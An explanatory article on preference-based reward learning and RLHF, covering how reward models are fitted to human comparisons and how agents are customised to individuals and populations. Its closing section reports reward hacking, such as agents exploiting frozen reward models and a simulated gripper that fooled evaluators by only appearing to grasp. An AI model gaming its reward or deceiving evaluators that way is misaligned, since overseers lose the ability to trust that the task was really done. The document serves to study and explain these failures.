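# Customising agents by learning rewards from preferences, and the problem of spurious correlations

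## How an agent is trained from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a language model, from people's choices between pairs of its behaviours. A person watches two short recordings, or reads two answers, and picks the better one. Researchers fit a scoring function to many of these choices, then train the agent to score highly. Versions of the idea had been tried on small problems for several years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to neural networks, simulated robots and Atari video games. Today's chat assistants are trained with methods that descend from this one. A recurrent weakness is that the score can depend on something that merely accompanied what people liked, so an agent may score highly while doing something nobody wanted.

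### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical *reward* at each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. For example, in Reacher, a standard simulated task, a robot arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which the simulator describes with a short list of numbers: the angles and speeds of the joints, the coordinates of the target, and the gap between fingertip and target. An *action* is a pair of turning forces, one per joint. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, a recorded sequence of observations and actions. A *clip* is a short piece of a trajectory.

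For Reacher the designers could simply write the reward down. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give it as

$$r = -\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert - \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

that is, minus the distance to the target, minus the sum of the squared forces. An arm resting on the target earns about zero and everything else earns less. This is the *true reward*: the function that scores behaviour as the person, or the experimenter's stand-in for a person, really values it. In preference-based learning the agent never receives it. The agent receives the output of a *reward model*, a function (usually a neural network) fitted to people's comparisons.

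The gap between fingertip and target and the forces are *causal features*, inputs on which the true reward depends. The joint speeds are *nuisance features*, or distractors, which are also inputs but make no difference to the true reward once the gap and the forces are fixed. A nuisance feature can still correlate with people's choices. If the arms that moved fast in the recordings also happened to end up near the target, speed will correlate with approval. A link like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, is a *spurious correlation*. It causes problems under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it is later used in. Policy training routinely causes such a shift because its purpose is to change what the agent does.

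### From behaviour to pairs of clips

Training runs as a loop. The policy acts, and its behaviour is recorded. A program shows a person pairs of clips from the recordings and stores the person's choices in a database. The reward model is refitted to the database, the policy trains on the new scores, and its changed behaviour is recorded for the next round. In Christiano and colleagues' system, these processes ran at the same time. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for such methods, describes the loop as two alternating steps, one for the policy and one for the reward model.

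The first recordings can come from an untrained policy, which needs no preparation. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of all their comparisons from one. However, random movements look much the same from clip to clip, so a choice between two of them carries little information. PEBBLE, an algorithm that Lee and colleagues test, addresses this by letting the agent practise before it has a task, with the sole goal of reaching varied states. If a competent policy already exists, recordings can be made from that instead. Tien and colleagues mixed random actions into an expert's behaviour in proportions from none to all, which produced behaviour ranging from skilled to hopeless. This method suits experiments, but someone who wants a new behaviour rarely has an expert in it.

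The environment can also reveal the task. Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over, and Atari games display a score. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings and blacked out the scores so that the agent's only information about the task came from the comparisons.

The best clip length depends on the task and on how the labelling budget is counted. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. They found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, viewing time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this was so. Later results differ because the studies budget different things. *SP3O* (2026) fixes the number of time steps that a judge can view, so $N$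 steps yield $N/2L$ pairs of clips of length $L$. With 3,000 steps, that means 1,500 pairs of single moments or 30 pairs of 50-step clips. The judge's errors hurt learning with very short clips, and too few comparisons hurt it with very long ones, so an intermediate length works best. *LEMUR* (2026) instead fixes the number of questions at 300 per teacher, so longer clips use no more of the budget, and they gave better results. On simulated walking, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports about equal performance with clips of 25 and 200 steps in most cases, possibly because a gait repeats itself and a short clip is enough to show it.

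The simplest way to choose which pairs to show a person is at random. The main alternative is to choose pairs on which the current reward model is unsure, so that the person's time goes to comparisons whose answer is in doubt. Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the three predictions differed most. In their tests, this hurt performance on some tasks. But Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty-based selection beat random selection on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged walker, and *LEMUR* reports a consistent but small gain.

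One reason for the mixed record may be that pairs on which reward models disagree are often hard for people too. When *DAPPER* (2025) showed people pairs of very similar behaviours, they judged around 60% of the pairs indistinguishable. To avoid this problem, *CLARIFY* (2025) first keeps only pairs that are likely to be clearly distinguishable, then picks those with the greatest disagreement. Lee and colleagues' favourable result came from simulated teachers, which compute their answers from the true reward and so can detect small differences. The case for disagreement-based selection is weaker with human judges, and random selection remains a reasonable default.

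### Recording the choice

A person could score each clip instead of comparing two, but Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people gave them more consistently. To test whether comparisons also had advantages unrelated to human limitations, they had a program score each clip with its exact total reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, probably because rewards there vary widely in size and are hard to predict as raw numbers. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

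The meaning of a rater's choice depends partly on the instructions. Christiano and colleagues told raters to pick the clip in which better things happen, to judge only what they saw, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For Reacher, they added that being near the target for a while and far from it for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A reward that simply subtracts distance could score two such clips equally, so the instructions had already determined part of the reward.

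Raters had two further buttons. "Tie" meant that the clips looked about equally good, and the database recorded it as half a vote for each. "Can't tell" meant that the rater could not follow or evaluate what was happening, and the system discarded the pair. The distinction matters because only a tie carries information, namely that the two clips deserve about the same score. Lee and colleagues found that on Quadruped, a simulated teacher that declared ties between nearly equal clips was more useful than one that always picked the marginally better clip.

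Some studies nevertheless force a choice. *PAWS* (2026) had ten people compare side-by-side videos of a robot, 50 pairs each per task, with no tie option. This is quick and gives every label the same form, but on close pairs it will record nearly random choices as preferences. Discarding ties can also distort results. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were concentrated among closely matched models, and that dropping them made the differences between models look larger than counting each tie as half a vote for each model. That study concerns the ranking of finished models, but discarding ties would also remove evidence that two options are close from a reward model's training data.

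### Fitting the reward model

The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ for the sums of its outputs over the steps of the first and second clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}.$$

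Suppose the sums are 3 and 2. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Equal sums give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' points to predict the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting means adjusting the network until its predictions agree with the recorded choices as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the *cross-entropy loss*,

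$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[ \mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1) \right],$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in the database and $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is the label: (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second, (½, ½) for a tie. In the worked case, a choice of the first clip adds $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, to the loss. A choice of the second adds $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31. Each round of fitting nudges the parameters so as to raise the sum of the chosen clip relative to the other, and the nudge is stronger the more the choice went against the prediction. The label does not reveal which moment of the clip, or which feature of it, earned the choice. The network has to work that out from many pairs.

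Only the difference between the sums enters the formula. Sums of 103 and 102 give the same 73% as 3 and 2, so comparing equally long clips can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step. The constant is harmless if all the agent's episodes have the same length, because it adds the same amount to every trajectory. It matters if the agent can end an episode early, because a positive constant rewards it for prolonging the episode and a negative one for finishing quickly. Suitably chosen pairs can determine the constant, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) devoted a second stage of its data collection to such pairs.

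How often people choose the better clip indicates how much better it is. If they choose it 73% of the time, a difference in reward of 1 fits and a difference of 2 does not. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, choices with exactly this kind of noise reveal the sizes of differences in reward, whereas perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order. Human errors may not have the form this result assumes. In practice, Christiano and colleagues did not rely on the raw scale, but shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before passing them to the policy.

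The basic formula implies that errors vanish as the difference between clips grows, but people press the wrong key at some constant rate however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which turns the predicted probability into $0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$. The 73% in the example becomes 71%, but the effect is much larger at the extremes. If the sums differ by 10 and the person picks the lower clip, the plain formula adds about 10 to the loss and the adjusted one adds about 3, so a single mistake has much less influence on the fit.

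Each of the three networks in the ensemble trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the final reward was the average of their normalised outputs. Using three networks takes three times the computation of one, but it evens out their individual quirks and makes it possible to select comparisons by how much the networks disagree. To guard against memorising the labels, the researchers also held back part of the data for each network and tuned a penalty on large parameters so that the loss on the held-back comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. However, the held-back pairs come from the same recordings as the rest, so a spurious correlation in the recordings will appear in both.

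The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward it contains. They may instead judge it by *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible from the same starting point. A clip of a robot making good progress from a bad position contains little reward but also little regret, so it would rate poorly on the first account and well on the second. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* presents these as competing accounts. Summed reward remains the common default, largely because calculating regret requires knowing the best possible behaviour, which is what the training is supposed to find.

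### Training the policy, then repeating or stopping

Once a reward model exists, in principle any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent, using the model's output in place of the true reward. But the reward keeps changing as new comparisons arrive. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, since the scores on old experience are out of date. On the robot tasks they also adjusted a bonus for varied actions, so that the agent would keep exploring after its reward had changed. Learning only from fresh experience is wasteful, so PEBBLE keeps the old experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same pre-training and the same way of selecting pairs, and PEBBLE did better in most environments.

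The largest choice is when people give their judgements. With *offline feedback*, people make all the comparisons before policy training begins. Tien and colleagues built up to 52,326 pairs from 324 trajectories this way, fitted the reward model until its loss on held-back pairs stopped falling, froze it, and trained the policy for a million steps. Offline feedback is convenient because raters can work at any time, several researchers can reuse one dataset, and nobody has to wait for a half-trained agent. With *online feedback*, people keep judging the agent's current behaviour while it trains, so when the policy reaches situations absent from the early recordings, people see clips of them. Christiano and colleagues found that offline feedback performed poorly and could lead to bizarre behaviour, as in Pong, and concluded that people should in general give feedback throughout policy training.

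With online feedback, the designer must choose how to spread the questions over training. Christiano and colleagues asked many at the start and gradually fewer, and on the robot tasks the rate had halved after two million frames. The early questions give the policy a sensible direction, and the later ones keep the reward model up to date. On Atari, the team also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new situations would carry enough weight. The exact schedule seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues compared constant, falling and rising rates with the same total number of questions and saw no big difference in most environments.

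The budget usually determines when to stop. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. At three to five seconds per answer, that took between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. They estimated that 5,500 comparisons would cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, against some $25 for computing, and saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further. In a benchmark task the experimenter can check the result against the true reward, but in real use no such function exists, so someone has to watch the agent and decide whether it does what they wanted.

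### The same recipe for language models

With language models, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt serves as the state and the whole answer as the action. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in the standard version the model writes one answer, receives one score for it, and the episode ends, so there is no sequence of states. People compare two answers to the same prompt. The reward model is typically a language model with an added output that produces a single number. It trains on the same Bradley-Terry loss, with that number replacing the sum of rewards over a clip.

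The policy's starting point differs more. A robot's policy usually starts from random behaviour, whereas a language model arrives with broad abilities that careless training could spoil. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for answers differ. A smaller $\beta$ lets training move the model further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to raise the score.

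OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, and later used the same methods for ChatGPT. Leading models now go through many more stages of training, and comparisons supply only part of the signal. For mathematics and code, developers often have a program check the answers and reward the correct ones. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Where developers still use a reward model, Lambert says it supplies the reward as the environment does in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it is learned from people's choices.

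## Why comparisons are used to customise agents

Customising an agent can mean teaching it a task for which nobody has written a reward, such as a backflip. It can also mean fitting the agent to one person, who may want a robot arm to hand over a cup slowly, or to a population of users who disagree. Comparisons became well known for teaching new tasks, and researchers have since applied them to individuals and populations with more mixed results. For any of these purposes, people could instead write a reward, demonstrate the behaviour, rate it, or describe it in words.

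### Writing the reward by hand

To write a reward, someone has to express the goal as a formula over quantities a program can measure. Where this is possible, it is usually the best choice, because the formula can score millions of attempts without human labour or labelling mistakes. Writing such a formula is difficult when the goal is easy to recognise but hard to define. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

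The backflip is a case where both approaches were tried side by side. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a reward to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, flip backwards. In compact notation it was

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05b),$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ the height of the body, $p$ the power of the joints and $b$ the speed of backward travel. The robot did flip, but much less elegantly than one trained from comparisons. The formula has no term for elegance, and it is hard to see what that term would be. With comparisons, an evaluator made about 900 choices in under an hour while the policy gathered some 70 hours of simulated experience. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

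Christiano and colleagues taught two more new behaviours in the same way. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, again in under an hour. An agent in the driving game Enduro learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300 comparisons, although the game's own score rewards overtaking them. It stayed almost exactly level much of the time, but changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by eye.

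For a stricter test, they hid the known reward of eight simulated robot tasks and trained agents from 700 human comparisons per task. These agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. However, each task had only one run with human labels, and one of the researchers provided the labels for two of the tasks. With 1,400 labels from a program that knew the true reward, agents did slightly better than with the reward itself, perhaps because the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward. Human judgement sometimes helped in a similar way. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels worked better than the program's because the instructions told people to favour an upright posture. In the Atari game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting agent outperformed one trained on the score. Results on other Atari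 games were more mixed, and in Qbert the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level.

A programmed reward can also differ from what people like to watch. Five volunteers labelled robot clips for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), and in some pairs most of them preferred the clip with the lower programmed reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This favours comparisons if the robot will work beside these people, because their view of its movements is then part of the goal. If it only has to reach a target quickly, their preference for smooth movement introduces errors into the labels. OpenAI notes that the method works only as well as the evaluator can judge what looks right.

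### Demonstrating the behaviour

A demonstration records what to do at every step, so it contains far more detail than a choice between two clips. But the person must be able to perform the task with the agent's body and controls. Few people could steer a many-jointed robot through a run, and they can't demonstrate a backflip to it by doing one themselves. An agent that only imitates is also unlikely to become much better than its teacher. Comparisons avoid both problems because people can judge a performance they couldn't give themselves.

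One weakness of comparisons is that people can choose only among things the agent has already done. If the agent never finds the right behaviour by chance, no clip will show it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) therefore combined comparisons with demonstrations. The agents first imitated an expert's recorded play and then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons. With about 1,000 comparisons, this method beat pure imitation in 7 of 9 games, and the agents reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare and hard to find.

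Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and even a single recorded game often helped. They worsened results in Enduro, probably because the expert was not very good at it. Most of the labels in these experiments came from a program with access to the game's score. Human labels gave similar results in most games but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Agents could also learn to exploit a reward model once it stopped receiving new labels, which the next section discusses.

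In robotics, comparisons can teach what demonstrations leave out. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget about its distance from a bystander. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on an existing method that sorts the features of a task into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The system keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no effect on the reward. It then asks for comparisons that differ mainly in the poorly taught features, and can tell the person which features those are. In simulation, this recovered the reward 13% better than the standard method after five comparisons, and 11% better after ten.

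Twelve people then tried the system, answering ten comparisons per task. Both the corrected starting point and the explanations improved the learned reward. But the researchers had told participants what the robot should value and had given the system the correct sorting of features, so real use would be harder. Participants reported much lower physical demand than a separate group who had guided a robot arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference was not statistically significant, and there was no clear sign that comparisons took less mental effort.

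### Giving a rating

Comparisons tend to be more consistent than ratings because ratings require a stable scale. One person may call "slow" what another calls "medium", and the same person's standards may drift over an afternoon. However, if two clips both show a robot swinging a knife too close to someone, ratings can mark both as unacceptable, while a comparison records only which was less bad.

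A questionnaire may be enough when there are only a few known settings to adjust. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis to customise a kitchen robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and spoken or typed comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Covering every pair of configurations would have taken 153 comparisons. Participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. This was a harsh test, because a system that chose its questions well would have needed fewer comparisons, but it shows how badly the method can suit people who find each answer tiring.

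### How little a comparison tells the agent

A forced choice between two clips carries at most one *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A predictable choice carries less. If the reward model is already 90% sure which clip the person will choose, and that confidence is justified, the choice carries at most 0.47 bits. The 700 choices used for each of the 2017 robot tasks therefore carried at most 700 bits, about as much as a computer uses to store one line of text. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person provides only a few hundred bits per hour.

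A neural network has so many adjustable parameters that many different reward functions are consistent with the same choices. A customised reward therefore depends heavily on which features happened to vary together in the clips and on which patterns the network fits most easily.

Ranking several options at once yields more information than choosing between two. Four clips can be ordered in 24 ways, so a full ranking gives up to 4.6 bits, and asking people for the reasons behind a choice could add more. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users who each gave 30 rankings of four behaviours. They measured how closely the learned preferences matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Averaged over the 30 rounds, their own method scored 0.88 when four features mattered and 0.52 when 32 did. A rival method that always chose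 the most informative question scored 0.93 and 0.37.

The most informative question can be discouraging to answer. It compares behaviours that the current model scores about equally, which tend to be mediocre late in training. The person keeps seeing poor options and concludes that the robot is not learning, even though the model is improving. Dennler and colleagues therefore draw candidates from around the best behaviour found so far and show the user a few that look clearly different. They tested this with people teaching a robot arm to hand over objects and a social robot to make expressive gestures, and report that users preferred this method to the alternatives.

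### Fitting one person

The shortage of data matters most when all of it has to come from one user. People differ enough to make customisation worthwhile. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), 12 people taught a robot how much distance to keep from a person in different circumstances. Six wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five variations on it. Participants' ratings of the result improved as more questions were used in training, levelling off somewhere between 50 and 100. That is manageable for one feature, but a household robot would have many to learn.

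Once a good personal reward model has been learned, it must be used to change what the agent does. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes three ways to do this for language models. Training a separate policy for each user is the most direct but takes the most resources. Another option is to use the user's reward model to guide a shared model while it generates an answer. The third is to generate several complete answers with the shared model and use the reward model to select one, which requires no further training but is limited to answers the shared model already produces.

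### Fitting a population

Pooling many users' comparisons to fit one reward can make up for scarce data if the users want the same thing, but it can fail if they disagree. Suppose two people are teaching a robot arm to hand over a cup. The first values a fast handover at 2, a medium one at 1 and a slow one at 0, while the second reverses these values. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first person chooses fast over slow 88% of the time and the second does so 12% of the time, which averages to 50%. They choose fast over medium 73% and 27% of the time, which also averages to 50%. With equal numbers of answers from each person, every pair averages to 50%, so the best-fitting reward gives all three speeds the same score.

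The arm's speed then depends on chance or on some other feature, even though both people care about speed. If each person dislikes large departures from their preferred speed much more than small ones, the pooled reward favours the medium speed, which is neither person's first choice. In both cases the labels are correct, and the problem comes from fitting one reward function to two people.

The problem remains when one group is slightly larger than the other. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while choosing at random in proportion to the votes disappoints everyone about half the time. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, warn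 that a model tuned to average preferences may serve some groups badly. They add that users' traits can distort the fit when people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

A compromise is to sort users into a few groups. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, assign each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels, refit each group's model, and repeat. They tested this on four simulated walking robots with 30 simulated users, who differed in how much they valued qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. Each user marked 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. Three or five groups gave better results than a single pooled reward or a separate reward for each user, on average and for the least satisfied 30% of users. Pooling mixed conflicting preferences, and each user alone provided too few labels to learn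 a good reward. Groups also leave fewer policies to check before release than separate rewards do, which matters for devices such as medical exoskeletons. The researchers have not yet tested the method with real people.

Another approach is to share the features across users and learn only their weights individually. Barreto and colleagues write the reward of user $h$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

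$$r_h(x, y) = w_h \cdot \phi(x, y),$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features learned from everyone's comparisons and $w_h$ is that user's list of weights. For a new user, only $w_h$ has to be fitted. To test this, they invented raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. There are 8,192 such raters. If all are equally likely, identifying one exactly takes 13 bits, so ten comparisons cannot suffice. Ten were nevertheless enough to predict a new rater's choices about 70% of the time.

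The features have to come from training that distinguishes between raters. When the researchers took features from an ordinary pooled reward model and fitted personal weights to them, the result was no better than the pooled model. This is what the handover example would suggest, because if opposed tastes cancel out, pooled training does little to make the model represent the feature they concern. Their mathematical analysis also implies that, for a fixed number of comparisons, it is better to ask many people a few questions each than to ask a few people many questions. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) similarly argues that the training users must be diverse enough to reveal every feature that matters for individual recommendations.

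With shared features, an agent still needs feedback from the individual user. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which describes an assistant trained on simulated users, concludes that population data can identify the dimensions on which people differ but cannot fully determine each person's preferences. For example, an assistant may know that people differ on brevity but still need to learn whether a particular user wants short answers.

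### When it is enough to say what you want

The simplest way to find out what a user wants is often to let them say it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions. Both answers in a pair were of good general quality, but only one met the criteria that mattered to the user who had asked. Without information about the user, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer at most 76% of the time in any subject area. Adding the user's raw history of past questions lowered accuracy. Converting that history into a short list of likely criteria reversed the drop and often raised accuracy above its original level. With the true criteria, accuracy was nearly perfect.

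That last result partly follows from the setup, because the same criteria guided how the answers were written. It still suggests that capable models can easily apply a person's criteria when given them. A user who wants short answers without jargon can say so in one sentence, which is more direct than fitting a reward model to dozens of their choices.

Inferring criteria from examples is harder for a model than following stated criteria. When Barreto and colleagues put ten of a rater's choices into the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the models predicted the rater's further choices no better than chance. Those are 2024 models and the raters had artificial tastes, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do, but it shows that giving a model examples of a preference is not equivalent to stating it.

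Language can also replace reward learning on robots, within limits. Shankar and colleagues used a language model to turn comments such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" into rules for the robot's speed, distance and notifications. Participants largely agreed that the settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe. Translating comments directly into rules had caused severe logical errors in pilot tests, so the researchers had the model first identify the physical or psychological need behind each comment. They did not test the final behaviour against behaviour learned from comparisons, because the comparison sessions had ended too early to yield a complete model.

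The study assumed the robot's skill, since a person operated its arm by remote control and the comments only had to adjust its settings. Instruction makes reward learning unnecessary when the agent has the skill and follows instructions reliably, and the user can put the preference into words. Instructions would not have produced Hopper's backflip, because Hopper neither had the skill nor understood language. A capable model might now write a better reward formula than the researchers did in two hours, but someone would still have to watch the result and decide whether it looked right. Comparisons remain most useful where people know what they want only when they see it, as with the grace of a movement or the tone of a reply.

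## Early reports of learned rewards going wrong

The researchers who first fitted neural-network rewards to comparisons also published cases where the method failed. Agents earned high predicted reward by doing something nobody wanted, a problem called *reward hacking*. This also happens with hand-written rewards, but when the reward is learned, it is less obvious how the fault got in. The published cases point to four sources: behaviour that the comparisons never covered, judges who could not see what was happening, cues that merely accompanied success, and labels that were mistaken or expressed something other than the task.

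### Behaviour missing from the comparisons

In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and each scores by getting it past the other's paddle. Christiano and colleagues trained Pong agents on 5,000 comparisons collected at the start of training. A program that knew the game's score labelled the comparisons, so the labels contained no human error. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and their rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

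The researchers explain that the situations an agent meets change as it learns, so a reward model fitted only to early play captures only part of the true reward. They do not give details for Pong, but one likely explanation is that a beginner misses most balls and hardly ever scores, so when two of its clips differ, the worse one is usually the one in which it loses a point. The comparisons therefore contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little that scoring is good. An agent can then earn nearly all of the model's reward by never missing, even if it never scores. An endless rally is worth zero in the game's own scoring, which is better than losing every point but far from winning.

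Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) reported the opposite fault in another Atari game, Boxing, in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They fitted rewards to three comparisons of weak play. The fitted reward put a high weight on landing punches but did not account for the risk of taking them, so the agent stayed close to its opponent to score hits and left itself open to punches.

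Better coverage did not remove the problem. For each of nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run, which had received 6,800 program-generated labels spread over the whole of training. They froze this model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though their reward model no longer changed, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, predicted reward rose during training while the true score fell sharply.

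Poor optimisation and labelling errors can't explain this pattern, because the new agents were able to raise the reward they received and the labels came from the game's own score. Each reward model had also already been used to train one successful agent. Most likely, the new agents learned along a different path and reached situations where the model's scores were wrong and no comparison had corrected them. Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting reward hacking when they kept adding labels during training, a remedy discussed later.

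Some of the errors concerned timing. Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted with true reward over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps, and found a closer match over the longer stretches. Suppose a reward model gives an agent reward for approaching a treasure instead of for picking it up. Over a normal game the total predicted reward is about right, because players who approach a treasure usually take it. But an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth in front of the treasure.

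Javed and colleagues built a simpler example of missing coverage with the two-jointed Reacher arm. They added a region to the table where the arm might do harm, and fitted rewards to five comparisons between recordings in which the arm never entered it. The reward had only two inputs, whether the fingertip was at the target and whether it was in the region. The comparisons did not determine the second input's weight, so values from −1 to +1 fitted equally well, and the standard method happened to produce a positive one. The researchers then moved the targets so that the region sometimes lay in the way. The resulting agent spent an average of 28 of its 200 steps inside the region and only 17 at the target. This failure required no misleading correlation, because the comparisons contained no information about the region.

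### Judges who could not see what happened

OpenAI reported a different kind of failure in 2017. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched on video. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved of these clips because they had trouble judging depth from a flat image.

The reward model in this case assigned high reward to the clips that people had chosen, and it would probably have predicted their choices on new clips well. The error occurred earlier, when the evaluators mistook an apparent grasp for a real one. In Pong, by contrast, an evaluator comparing an endless rally with a winning shot would have picked the winning shot, and that label would have helped to correct the model. More labels would not have helped with the gripper, because people would have kept approving the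 same illusion. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

A milder version of the problem can arise when judges see everything but apply a different standard from the researchers'. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier project that trained language models to summarise text. The project's labellers rated the summaries highly, but its researchers thought them fairly poor. The labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model copied a great deal.

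For their own project, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. Labellers and researchers eventually agreed on 77% of a sample of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This agreement shows that the labellers had learned the researchers' standard, but it would not have exposed an illusion like the gripper's, which could fool both groups.

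### Cues that only accompanied success

The clearest early example of a spurious correlation is TrashBot, a simulated robot that Javed and colleagues designed to pick up litter in a white area while avoiding its grey borders. The reward could depend on whether the robot was in the white area, whether it was in the grey area, and whether it picked up a piece of litter. One of the researchers recorded runs by steering the robot, and the robot received three comparisons between these recordings, meant to show that litter was worth collecting and that grey areas were bad. But all the litter lay in the white area, so being there correlated with approval even though it was not a reason for it.

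The standard method put a heavy weight on litter and a small positive weight on being in the white area. The robot trained on this reward mostly stayed in the white area and picked up an average of 2.6 pieces in 100 steps. Copying the better recordings averaged 3.4 pieces, and the researchers' method, which guards against several possible rewards at once, averaged 8.4.

The spurious weight only partly explains this result. The litter was in the white area, so a robot could earn both rewards at once, and the best policy under the learned reward would still have collected litter. Javed and colleagues suggest that training got stuck on the easier reward, which the robot received at every step for staying put. A stronger learning algorithm might have done better with the same faulty reward. The researchers also averaged over many rewards that fitted the comparisons. The averaged reward gave the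 white area and litter roughly equal weight, and the robot trained on it collected only 1.6 pieces.

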